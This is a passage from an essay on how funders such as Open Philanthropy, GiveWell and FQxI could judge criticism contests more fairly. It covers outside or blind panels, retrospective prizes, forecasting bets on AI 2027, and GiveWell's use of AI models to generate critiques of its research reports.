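| Retrospective prizes | Neglect of old or slow-working critiques | No income for critics while they write |

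Separate prizes from staff and outside judges would do much to settle the dispute between Thorstad and Larks. Open Philanthropy could have split its $225,000 in half, with staff awarding one half to the essays that informed them most and outsiders awarding the other to the essays they thought soundest. Chris Leong suggested something similar in the 2023 discussion. He thought Open Philanthropy's contest was fine as it was, but saw a case for a later one that looked for more of a consensus. An essay that won only the outsiders' prize would be especially interesting because it would show the funder where respected people thought it was missing something.

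An outside panel would make the duty to reply easier to meet. No funder could write a serious answer to 341 entries, but it could answer the three that the panel ranked highest, as Harris did for a single essay. The funder might still reply badly, but readers could then compare its answer with the critique.

Michael Nielsen suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism, perhaps united by some other ideology, and thought they might reach different conclusions. Larks's objection to the social conservative is even stronger here, since a whole panel of socialists might choose the most socialist essay. But the funder wouldn't have to follow the panel's advice. If the opponents and the insiders both ranked the same critique near the top, neither group's ideology would easily explain its success. The hard part might be finding opponents willing to read dozens of essays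 for a movement they dislike.

Funders can afford to pay outside judges. The Rootclaim judges earned about $50 an hour. The 2022 panel cast nearly 800 votes, so if each reading took an hour, paying the whole panel at that rate would have cost about $40,000, a third of the prize money. Having two outsiders read a random fifth of the entries, as the engineering colleges did with the readings in Gujarat, would have cost about $7,000. If the outsiders agreed with the insiders about most essays but rated attacks on the sponsor much higher, the organisers would have reason to suspect bias in how the insiders judged those attacks. The Future Fund's jury of forecasters would have been a narrower check of this kind.

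Publishing reasons, as the 2022 organisers did for every winner, is easier still and doesn't require outsiders, but any bias is more likely to show in the reasons for rejecting an essay. The 2022 contest had about 60 finalists, so explaining each losing finalist's rejection in a paragraph would have added roughly 30 paragraphs. Entrants who didn't want the publicity could have opted out.

GiveWell's $20,000 award for the deworming critique was in effect a retrospective prize. The critics had already persuaded GiveWell that its analysis needed to change, so nobody had to predict whether their argument would matter. But the chance of a later prize gives critics no income while they work, and a funder looking back will naturally remember the critiques it accepted. A critique it wrongly dismissed will have led to no change for it to reward. Outsiders could search for wrongly dismissed critiques,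 but they would be tempted, as readers of Sven Rone's essay were, to reward whoever happened to mention the thing that later went wrong.

### Who judges now

In the prizes and paid reviews of 2025 and 2026 most like these contests, the sponsors did most of the judging themselves. In 2026 Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, held an essay prize on topics such as how to spend the fortunes of AI companies' staff and how to make forecasting more useful. The organiser chose the winners himself, with one helper for the forecasting essays, according to Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*.

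Although the contest wasn't for criticism, one of the twelve essays argued that people had put a lot of work into forecasting without showing that it was useful. The organiser, who had helped build a forecasting site, disagreed with the essay but picked it anyway. He said he would have considered it for a higher prize if it hadn't arrived so late. The heads of two forecasting organisations defended their work in the comments. This is a small point in favour of sponsors as judges, though the essay could affect less than its subject suggests, because Coefficient Giving had already closed its forecasting fund.

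Manifund also left what the organiser called "slop" out of the public list of submissions. AI has made it very easy to write a passable essay, so contests will need more of this filtering. That gives more power to whoever does the filtering, and even a distinguished outside panel can't choose an essay it never sees.

The Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research in physics, came much closer to Thorstad's model in its 2025 essay competition. Under the rules from FQxI (2025), entrants had about four months to submit. At least two expert readers scored each eligible essay from 1 to 10, other entrants could rate it too, and a group of expert judges then had more than five weeks for their evaluation. The institute posted the essays publicly but hid the authors' names until it announced the results. Open Philanthropy, which wanted entrants to publish their work, could have used the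 same method to make its review blind. But the institute chose the expert readers, and the essays didn't criticise it, so the competition doesn't show how a sponsor would treat such a panel when the essays challenged its own beliefs.

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, let outsiders decide a different kind of challenge. In 2025 it invited sceptics of its *AI 2027* scenario to bet against it, and its round-up of reactions to the scenario reports the first two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI won't reach the group's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and Guillermo Rauch, a software executive, will judge the result. Jan Kulveit, a winner of the 2022 contest, bet that the scenario would prove less accurate than an older one by the same lead author. The judges of that bet will come from a list that includes Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock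 and the three best AI models of the day. Judges' own views on AI should matter less in these bets than in an essay contest, because the judges will mostly be comparing predictions with events.

GiveWell has relied more on its own staff. It rated how well it had fixed the 14 problems its red team found, giving itself scores from 4 to 8 out of ten, with an average of about 6.6. It called these scores subjective and explained each one, so readers can dispute them. But it also paid $197,000 for an outside review of how its grants affect other funders.

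GiveWell's experiments with AI critics depend on the same staff. It tells a model to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms of a research report, check whether the report already covers them, and select the 15 best. GiveWell's researchers then decide which are useful. In January 2026 GiveWell asked outsiders to suggest better prompts and critiques. One reply, *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, blamed the disappointing results on how GiveWell had organised the process rather than on the model.

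GiveWell itself judges which AI critiques of its work are useful, so the share it counts as useful is its own estimate. It could test that estimate by asking outside specialists to rate a mix of critiques that its researchers had accepted and rejected, without telling them which were which. This would test the judging more cleanly than any essay contest could, because the hope of a grant can lead people to soften their criticism or not enter a contest, but it doesn't affect an AI model's critiques.
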